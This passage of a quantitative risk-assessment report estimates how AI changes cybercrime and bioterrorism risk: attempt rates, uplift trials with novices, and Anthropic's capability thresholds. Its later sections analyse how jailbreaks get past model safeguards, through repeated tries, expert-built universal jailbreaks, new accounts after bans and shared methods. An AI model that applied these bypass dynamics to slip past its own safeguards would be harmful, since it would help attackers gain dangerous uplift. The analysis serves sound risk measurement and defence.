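Lukosiute and colleagues calculated the two scaled figures by dividing the FBI total by the assumed share reported, then multiplying by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the American one. Changing only the assumed reporting rate changes the result ninefold. For their own estimate, they scaled up a UK survey of businesses and a US survey of individuals, which gave about $200 billion each, and added $100 billion for spending on defence.

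Cybersecurity Ventures says in *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) that it reached its much larger figure by compounding growth from $3 trillion in 2015. The figure includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which Lukosiute and colleagues leave out because they are hard to measure. This wider definition explains some of the gap, but the figure is also extrapolated from an old forecast rather than measured. In *'What a fool I was'*, the journalists Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026) describe a more ordinary gap for scams, between $15.9 billion in reported losses and estimates of more than $500 billion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, sensibly use the FBI's total as a lower bound and $500 billion as a guide to the order of magnitude.

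If $500 billion is about right, a 20% rise caused by AI would add $100 billion a year, which some AI companies treat as severe harm. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such a rise directly, because the uncertainty in the total is several times larger than the rise. They suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in employment at fraud operations.

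Losses are also a poor guide to the number of attempts. A loss of $400 billion could come from 400 million attempts averaging $1,000 each or from 40 million averaging $10,000. Analysts can't infer the number of offenders from the number of incidents either, because one fraudster can have thousands of victims. They don't need the number of offenders as long as each offender makes about the same number of attempts from year to year, but a model that writes and sends scam messages changes how many attempts each offender makes.

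Plentiful data on ordinary cybercrime also doesn't help with the worst cases. *Threat Modeling*, a research page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout for around 100 million people lasting roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

### Biological attack: two events in 50 years

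Floods are also rare, but hydrologists still estimate how often they happen. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains the limits of these estimates. A river may have only 50 to 100 years of measurements, and an estimate of the once-in-1,000-years flood based on them is very uncertain. Hydrologists can extend the record with geological traces of ancient floods, but terrorism leaves no such traces. The department instead asked experts, in practice whichever ones were available, to judge attackers' intent and capability. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of the department, cut the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10 so that its priorities would depend less on those judgements.

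For biological attacks, even counting past events takes judgement, because no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses Rose Hadshar's database of groups that sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hadshar asked which of these groups would have pursued an epidemic agent if they could. Between 1970 and 2024, there was one strong case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. Hadshar judged these to be worth about 2.5 cases in all. Two events in 50 years is a reasonable round figure.

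The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of k events in T years is

(λT)ᵏ e^(−λT) / k!

To estimate the rate λ from the count, an analyst needs a starting distribution for λ, called a prior. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√λ, is a standard choice when there is little other information. Combining it with the data gives a gamma distribution with shape k + ½ and rate T. Its mean is (k + ½)/T, which here is 2.5/50 = 0.05 events a year. The 90% interval runs from about 0.011 to 0.11 events a year, or from one event in 87 years to one in nine. Based on these figures, there is a 37% chance of at least one event in the next decade.

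The answer depends heavily on which cases count:

| Events counted in 50 years | Mean per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (epidemics started by terrorists) | 0.01 | 0.00004 to 0.038 |
| 1 (Aum Shinrikyo only) | 0.03 | 0.0035 to 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.011 to 0.11 |
| 7 (every possible case) | 0.15 | 0.073 to 0.25 |

The intervals for one event and seven events barely overlap, although they describe the same history. The interval for two events spans a factor of ten, which would equal one safety integrity level in a risk graph. The interval for zero events spans a factor of almost 1,000, or three levels, and that estimate depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior would double the mean for zero events from 0.01 to 0.02, but would raise the mean for two events only from 0.05 to 0.06.

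All these rates describe the people who could have tried in the past 50 years, before AI changed who is capable. The record also gives only the total number of attempts, which very different populations could produce. A rate of 0.05 attempts a year could come from 20 million science graduates, each with a 1 in 400 million chance of trying in a given year, or from 150,000 specialists, each with a 1 in 3 million chance. If AI gives many more novices the ability to attack, these two cases imply different numbers of future attempts, and nothing in the record shows which case is right.

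### Published estimates of intent

Righetti has made the most detailed public estimate of how many people would try. It covers individuals and very small groups who want to cause an epidemic. He first counts the people who have a relevant background and can afford the equipment, which he estimates would cost $10,000 to $100,000. To do this, he multiplies the number of Americans who graduate each year by the number of graduating classes still of working age, then scales the result to the world. He arrives at about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

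He then asks what share of them would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make such a virus. No dataset measures this, so he compares several indirect estimates. The last column shows how many people each rate implies among the 20 million STEM graduates.

| Basis | Attempts per billion people per year | Attempts per year by 20 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Known pursuit of biological agents, 1993–2024 | 10 | 0.2 |
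| Hadshar's cases, 1970–2024 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| Plots to kill a US president since 1945 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Extreme beliefs, and the share of believers who act | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | 100 | 2 |
| Righetti's overall figure, appendix | 1 | 0.02 |
| Righetti's overall figure, main text | 30 | 0.6 |

For the estimate based on beliefs, Righetti assumes that 0.05% to 0.5% of American adults hold apocalyptic, misanthropic or radical environmental views that could be used to justify an epidemic. He got this range partly by comparing the sizes of online forums for these views with those for mainstream movements, which is a rough method because some members are joking. He assumes that 2% to 8% of these people hold an extreme version of their views, that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those act violently each year, and that 10% to 50% of the violent acts would be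 attempts to cause an epidemic. The median result is one attempt by an American every ten years, but the 90% interval runs from 0.0056 to 1.7 attempts a year, a factor of 300.

In the survey, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, were asked the question. Two answers implied that one person in 1,000 would try in a year. Righetti calls that absurd and treats the survey's estimates as an upper limit.

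His two overall figures differ by a factor of 30. STEM graduates would make one attempt every 50 years at the appendix's rate (the appendix says 25, which doesn't match its own numbers) and one every 20 months at the main text's rate. At least part of the gap seems to come from an arithmetic error. The appendix spreads 32 presidential plots over all the years since the Second World War and gets one per 400 million adults per year. The main text gives 32 per 400 million, which is 32 times too high. The appendix's figure is therefore better supported, though its 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 20 per billion.

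Righetti gives biologists with doctorates ten times the rate of STEM graduates, or 300 per billion in the main text. These biologists are more likely to think of such an attack and to believe it would work, and the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. Righetti then applies the main text's rates only to people who could both make a virus and get past the practical obstacles. He finds about a 1% chance per year that one of them tries, with an interval from 0.1% to 8%. If the rates for all three groups were 30 times too high, the chance would be about 0.03% per year, or once in 3,000 years.

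The estimate also depends on how long an effort must last to count as an attempt. From terrorist case studies and the survey, Righetti estimates that of those who put in a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. At the main text's rate, 0.6 STEM graduates a year would start but only about 0.05 would last a year, which matches the rate from the historical record. The higher rate could be right if short attempts never become public, although the match may be a coincidence.

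### Hidden attempts, copycats and states

There is some evidence that many attempts stay hidden. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Local police in the US don't have to report a foiled plot to the federal government, and agencies may prefer not to publicize one.

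If only a share d of attempts becomes known, the true rate is the observed rate divided by d. An observed rate of 0.05 biological attempts a year would imply a true rate of 1.5 a year if d were one in 30. Ricin is much easier to make than a virus, so it probably attracts more people who give up or get caught early, and its ratio may not apply to viruses. The interval of 0.011 to 0.11 does not account for d. Government agencies with classified records could narrow this uncertainty more than any outside researcher.

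Copycats violate the Poisson model's assumption that events are independent. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people with no link to a group carried out half of them. Some studies also find that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. Clustering makes a long quiet period weaker evidence of safety and a burst weaker evidence of a permanently higher rate. If the two biological events had the same cause, they would count as one independent event, and the mean would drop to 0.03. But an obvious trigger doesn't always start a wave. COVID-19, for example, does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of ISIS or al-Qaeda.

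Analysts have to assess states one at a time, because a rate per million people means little for about 200 governments, each with its own laboratories, rivals and reasons for restraint. Righetti leaves state programmes out for separate analysis. Lukosiute and colleagues include damage from state espionage in their total, so the cybercrime baseline combines criminals, who respond to profit, with governments, which may not.

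### Whether access makes more people try

An AI model could help people who would have tried anyway, so that the number of attempts stays the same but more of them succeed. It could also lead others to try for the first time. The number of attempts then rises along with the success rate, and the two increases multiply.

Righetti assumes that if AI could coach novices through laboratory work and planning, the share of STEM graduates and others who try each year would double, while the share of biologists with doctorates who try would stay the same. He reasons that someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. Some of the people he interviewed thought that Aum Shinrikyo or Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible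 to them.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Most terrorists want attention or political change, and bombs and assassinations serve those aims with less work. An epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. These groups had reasons besides difficulty to avoid contagious weapons, so removing the difficulty might not change their choice. This argument is weaker for a lone attacker, who has fewer allies to protect.

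The doubling is a guess, and it would take a long time to find out if it is wrong. Suppose AI raised the rate of biological attempts from 0.05 to 0.1 a year. The chance of no attempt in the next ten years would fall only from 61% to 37%, so ten years without one would be weak evidence against the rise. It would take 60 years without an attempt for the evidence to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

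## Measuring AI uplift and the steps that still stop an attacker

Many attempts at serious harm fail, so an estimate must include the chance of success as well as the number of attempts. An AI model can change both. Researchers mostly measure this uplift by people's capability or performance, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026).

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) instead measures uplift by how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. The two measures can give different results. A model might make someone far better at planning an attack but add no harm, because that person still can't get the materials.

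### The choice of baseline

An uplift figure compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it depends on what the second group can use instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI and estimates their success largely from past attacks. Experimenters often let the comparison group search the internet. A developer deciding whether to release a model might compare it with models that attackers can already use.

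Suppose 10 out of 100 novices complete a task with a new model. With invented figures for the comparison group, the uplift could be any of these:

| What the comparison group may use | Successes out of 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search and other people's help, no AI | 5 | 2 times |
| Internet search only | 4 | 2.5 times |
| Internet search and an older model | 8 | 1.25 times |

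Real attackers can ask other people for help. Experimenters may forbid this to isolate the effect of AI, but the comparison group is then weaker than real attackers without AI, and the uplift can look larger than it is. Comparing a model with older ones suits a decision about a single release, but it can hide the total uplift from successive releases. Five releases that each multiplied the chance of success by 1.25 would together roughly triple it.

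Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses Kimi K3, an older model that was already available, as the baseline for Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. In a small trial without laboratory work, the difference between novices using Beam and novices using Kimi K3 was not statistically significant. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, and this one can't show how much either model helps compared with having neither.

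### Success, attempts and targets

Besides changing the chance of success and the number of attempts, AI can lead attackers to more valuable targets. Suppose an extortionist makes 100 attempts a year, succeeds in 2% of them and gets $10,000 each time, for a total of $20,000 a year. Doubling any one of those figures raises the total to $40,000, and doubling all three raises it to $160,000.

Murray and colleagues call better attacks "capability uplift" and more attacks "throughput uplift", and they count a larger ransom as part of the harm per successful attack. It may be wrong to combine gains measured in different settings, because someone who uses AI to contact ten times as many victims has less time for each one, and richer victims may have better defences. A trial that assigns everyone a task can measure only whether they succeed, because the experimenter has already decided who tries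 and what they attempt.

### An attack as a chain of steps

Most serious attacks take several steps, and failing at any one of them ends the attempt. The overall chance of success is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing a step for attempts that have got that far. Here is an abstract attack with five steps:

| Step | Chance of completing it | Most that perfect help could multiply overall success by |
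|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 20 |

The product is 0.00015, or about one success in 6,700 attempts. If an AI model raises the chance of success at the third step from 0.1 to 0.6, the product rises sixfold to 0.0009. Even perfect help on that step would raise the product only tenfold, to 0.0015. In general, help with one step can multiply overall success by at most 1/p, where p is the chance of completing that step without help.

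The fifth step is a bottleneck because 19 out of 20 attempts would still fail there even if AI made the first four steps certain to succeed. But the overall chance of success would have risen from 0.00015 to 0.05, a 333-fold increase, so uplift can be large even when a bottleneck keeps the chance of success low. Small gains also compound when a model helps at every step. Multiplying each of the five chances by 1.4 multiplies the overall chance by 5.4.

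Murray and colleagues also describe a definition that Rodriguez and colleagues use for cyberattacks, in which a bottleneck is any step that takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. The two definitions can give different bottlenecks, because nearly everyone may complete a step even if it takes a lot of resources.

The probabilities in the chain are easy to get wrong. If AI help with an early step lets less capable attackers through, the average chance of success at the next step falls, which offsets part of the gain. Murray and colleagues also advise leaving out steps that an attacker could skip and steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since counting one obstacle twice makes the overall probability too low. If an attack is split into very small steps, experts may each imagine a different route, and their combined estimates may not describe any real attack.

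The product also covers only one attempt. An attacker who could make 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.00015 chance of success, would expect 1.5 successes. Making that many attempts is plausible for some online crime but much less so for an attack that takes months in a laboratory.

### Lowering the skill an attack needs

Help with a hard step can also make an attack possible for people who previously couldn't carry it out. Suppose each skill level has a tenth as many motivated people as the level below it, with one person at the top level, 10 at the next and 100 at the one after that. Then 11 people can carry out an attack that requires the second-highest level. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, 111 people can, about ten times as many.

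The assumed factor of ten is not far from Righetti's figures for biology. His higher set of rates implies about 0.045 attempts a year by biologists with doctorates and 0.6 by people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. If AI let the second group do what only the first could do before, attempts by capable people would rise about 14-fold.

Multiplying the two effects, so that six times the success and ten times the people make 60 times the harm, can count the same help twice. Suppose 10 out of 100 motivated people can complete the third step. An analyst can describe this group as 10 capable actors or as 100 actors who each have a 0.1 chance of completing it. If AI lets 60 of the 100 complete it, success rises sixfold under either description. An analyst who multiplied the rise in capable actors by the rise in the average chance would wrongly get a 36-fold increase.

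Newcomers may also be worse at the other steps. Suppose ten skilled people each attempt the five-step attack once a year, which gives 0.0015 expected successes a year. AI then raises their chance of completing the third step to 0.6 and brings in 90 less-skilled people.

| Newcomers' chances with AI | Expected successes per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the skilled people at every step | 0.09 | 60 times |
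| Same, except 0.01 at the fifth step | 0.025 | 17 times |
| 0.1 at the third step and 0.01 at the fifth | 0.012 | 8 times |

Multiplying works only in the first row. It is safer to estimate each skill group separately, using that group's size and probabilities, and then add up the results.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with this kind of laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence.

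Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and could retry each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial came closer to measuring what the models could do than what the public could get from them.

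The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast for that outcome by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
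| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with AI cutting completion to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

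There are signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI completed cell culture about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

If that gain applied separately to each of the three core tasks, it would multiply completion of the whole sequence by 2.9, but the same statistical model estimated a multiplier of 1.32. One likely reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, so gains on separate tasks overlap.

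The counts also show how an early gain can disappear. About 53 people with AI and 42 without it completed cell culture, the first task, but only 4 (7.5%) and 5 (11.9%) of them, respectively, went on to complete the sequence. These numbers are too small to show that AI made the later tasks harder, but they are consistent with AI having helped some weaker participants complete the first task but not the rest.

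### Larger gains on a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer. Its 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. The 47 with a science or engineering background worked either with AI or without it, while the ten without a science background alternated between the two. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

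Both trials included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the gap. The participants and tasks differed, and so did the room for improvement. In cell culture, 55% of the comparison group succeeded without AI, so even perfect help could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8, not by four.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. That is plausible, although Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped the novices in their trial with cell culture.

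Scores on tests of the models themselves are an even less direct measure of success in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of practical virology questions on which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Experts write such questions in technical terms, but a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' own trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them. Analysts who ask experts to estimate chances of success from test scores have to allow for these differences.

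### Hands, materials and judgement

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up by practising or watching someone else, such as recognising whether cells look healthy. Hong and colleagues found that people with and without access to AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

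But a lack of tacit knowledge stopped fewer people than the researchers expected. They thought cell culture would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Molecular cloning and virus production stopped many more people. Part of the trouble with cloning was that the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

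The trial left out other obstacles. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to find money, equipment and materials without attracting attention. Each of these requirements lowers the overall probability of success, so the 5% to 7% completion rates overstate how often a novice would succeed outside the trial.

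If AI doesn't help with the steps missing from the trial, they lower success by the same proportion with and without it, and the uplift ratio stays the same. If AI does help with them, the trial's ratio is too low. The second case matters because the experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, for Anthropic described it as very strong at logistics and operational tradecraft, which are closer to the missing steps than to the laboratory tasks.

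### How Anthropic rates its newest models

Anthropic was already running trials of this kind in 2025, and was the only one of seven AI companies to report one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it added stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds.

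The company now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 means a model can stand in for the few specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A model that reaches CB-1 mainly increases the number of people who can attempt the chain of steps, while one that reaches CB-2 removes a bottleneck in it.

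Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It finds only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same weaknesses. The tests behind these ratings are described more fully for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with that model and score its uplift from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

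The testers also found errors that a novice would probably miss. The model got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as figures and gave overly optimistic plans until someone challenged it. People who knew what to challenge caught the mistakes, while others carried them forward. Expertise therefore remains useful for checking the model's answers, even when the model supplies most of the knowledge.

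Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, did not cross CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought the task would have been impossible in the time available without Mythos 5.2. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

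These figures suggest a large time saving on planning and research, perhaps sevenfold if a working day has eight hours. But they are estimates by graders and participants, and no comparison group tried the task. The baseline is again unclear, because "without Mythos 5.2" could mean without any AI or with an older model.

Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* similarly agrees that the earlier model, Mythos 5.1, probably falls short of CB-2. However, it objects that the decision depends on subjective scores from perhaps fewer than ten experts, with no sign that any outside organisation checked the evidence.

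The ratings describe what a model can do, but how much help a user can get from it depends on how it is released. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5.2 is available to organisations that apply for access. An attacker with a Fable account would get less help than the Mythos tests imply unless they found a way past the safeguards.

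### What a mid-2025 trial can show about late-2026 models

Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the most harm frontier models could do. Their participants used chat assistants from mid-2025, after four hours of training. Since then, models have improved a great deal, people have had more practice with them, and developers have connected them to software that lets them plan work and use tools. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore out of date as a measure of uplift, and the upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to newer models.

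The comparison group's results will stay relevant longer because they don't depend on any model. Five of 76 people completed the sequence with only the internet, so no model could have multiplied the completion rate under those conditions by more than about 15. Because so few people succeeded, the true limit on that multiplier could be from roughly 7 to 35.

The trial also shows which failures to check again. Better models should make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues say that newer tools built for biology already do. This could matter a lot, since cloning was one of the tasks that stopped most people. Better answers would help less if someone lacks manual skill, at least until models can watch the work and correct it, or until laboratory equipment automates more of it.

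Only another laboratory trial could measure the combined effect of these changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%, researchers would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If late-2026 models raised the rate to 40%, which Hong and colleagues originally planned for, a trial the size of theirs would almost certainly detect the increase.

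## What a failure probability means when attackers choose the inputs

Several of the uplift trials used models without some or all of their safeguards, so they measured how much help an attacker would get after bypassing those safeguards. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know how often attackers succeed in bypassing them.

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over some set of demands, but attackers look for demands that will get past the safeguard. If a safeguard stopped all but one in 1,000 harmful requests, its PFD for those requests would be 0.001, on the boundary between safety integrity levels (SIL) 2 and 3.

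Attackers' skill makes a large difference, according to *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemistry or cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 candidates at random from a stock of techniques, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more from the same stock.

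| Model | Universal, random candidates | Universal, expert's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Although the safeguard was the same, the expert's candidates worked against Gemini about 26 times as often as the random ones, a difference of more than one safety integrity level.

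### Repeated tries

Suppose each try gets past a safeguard with probability p = 0.001, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ,

which is 63% for 1,000 tries. The same formula applies to the tank, but at one demand a year it would take 1,000 years to reach 63%. A person with a computer might make 1,000 tries in a day. To keep the chance of any success over those tries down to 0.1%, the safeguard would need a PFD of about 0.000001, ten times stricter than the lowest target in SIL 4.

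Comparisons between jailbreaks often ignore the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses to each request when testing its own method but only one when testing the rival. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses.

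The formula also assumes that the safeguard is equally likely to fail on every request. An average failure probability of 0.001 could come from a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 tries on every request, or from one that always fails on one request in 1,000 and never on the rest. A person who needs the answer to one particular request and repeats it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it from the first safeguard but only a 0.1% chance from the second.

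Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this difference when they varied the randomness of a model's responses. At most settings, the average success rate on a single try stayed at about 20%. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried 50 harmful requests once each on an old open-weight model and recorded no successes. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, a language model judge counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes. They recommend reporting cumulative failure over many tries instead of relying on single tries. They warn that the formula for cumulative failure may not describe attackers who adapt, since a person who learns from a refusal may have a better chance on the next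 try.

### Detection and new accounts

A developer can limit the number of tries by closing accounts. Suppose that each failed try leads to detection and closure with probability d = 0.05. The chance that an account succeeds before it closes is

p / (p + (1 − p)d) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.0196,

or about 2%. If the attacker can open new accounts, about 35 of them bring the chance of success to one half.

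An account lasts about 20 tries on average, so 35 accounts allow about 690 tries, the same number needed for a 50% chance of success without detection. Detection forces the attacker to get a new account about every 20 tries but doesn't change each try's chance of working, so its value depends on how hard accounts are to get. If an account takes a minute to open, closures add about half an hour to the attack. If each account needs a different verified identity, many attackers would have to stop after one, with a 2% chance of success.

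Even if banned attackers can never return, a ban protects less well against many attackers than against one person. If 100 people each use one account, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

### Methods that many people can share

These calculations assume that one person's success doesn't help anyone else. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because people can pass it on.

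Imagine two safeguards that each face 1,000 attackers a year and have an average PFD of 0.1. Against the first, attackers succeed independently, so about 100 get through every year, usually between 80 and 120. Against the second, there is a 10% chance each year that a working method spreads. If it does, all 1,000 attackers get through, and otherwise none do.

For a safeguard of this kind, an analyst needs to know whether a working method of bypassing it exists, who has that method and how long it will keep working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested.

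Suppose a new method of bypassing a safeguard becomes public twice a year and the developer takes ten days to block it each time. The safeguard is then open for 20 days a year, or 5.5% of the time. A valve with a hidden fault for the same share of the time would have a PFD of 0.055. But this figure applies only to people who try on random days, and someone who waits until a method appears will almost certainly get through.

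The ten days also begin only when the developer learns of the method, so a method its discoverers keep private could work for much longer. On an open-weight model, a method works indefinitely because the developer no longer hosts the model and can't patch it.

### The parallel with software faults

A universal jailbreak resembles a systematic fault in software, for which IEC 61508 requires careful design methods instead of a measured failure rate. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes the omission of probabilities as deliberate. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a qualitative rating of a component's suitability for a function with a given safety integrity level (SIL). A component must be rated at least 3 to implement a SIL 3 function. Suppliers justify the rating with a list of techniques and analyses.

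In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) extends the argument to machine learning. She says techniques built for random hardware failures don't help engineers find the design problems that cause systematic failures.

Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, similarly argues that targeted attacks don't occur randomly and that a single newly discovered weakness can change an assessment immediately. He describes a draft security standard for industrial control systems that tried to calculate the required risk reduction by multiplying a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5, and dividing the result by 4, which it treated as the tolerable risk. The draft failed its vote. Braband objects that the scores were only ranks, which is also a weakness of attack-potential points.

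The parallel with software is imperfect because a language model may refuse a request and then answer it on the next try. Some safeguard failures therefore look random, and the formula for repeated tries fits them fairly well.

### A rate for a stated attacker

We can still define a rate for a particular attacker with a particular budget. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993) tentatively proposed treating a security breach as the counterpart of a system failure. A Chalmers University thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, discusses modelling breaches by the attacker's effort. The thesis says effort is likely to be a complicated variable that includes education, skill and experience.

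Chouldechova and colleagues give a more precise version for AI. They treat a measured success rate as an estimate that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make, and what resources and information those attackers have. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) adds an explicit budget that limits the number of strategies and the turns per strategy, and measures how soon an attack first succeeds within that budget. A developer could then say that an expert with ten hours has a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. That claim has a clear meaning, and a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) can check it.

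Timm and colleagues express the budget in dollars. Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that resisted every candidate, they estimate with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. But zero successes among 1,000 random candidates rule out only a success rate above about 0.3% at that confidence. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and the costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

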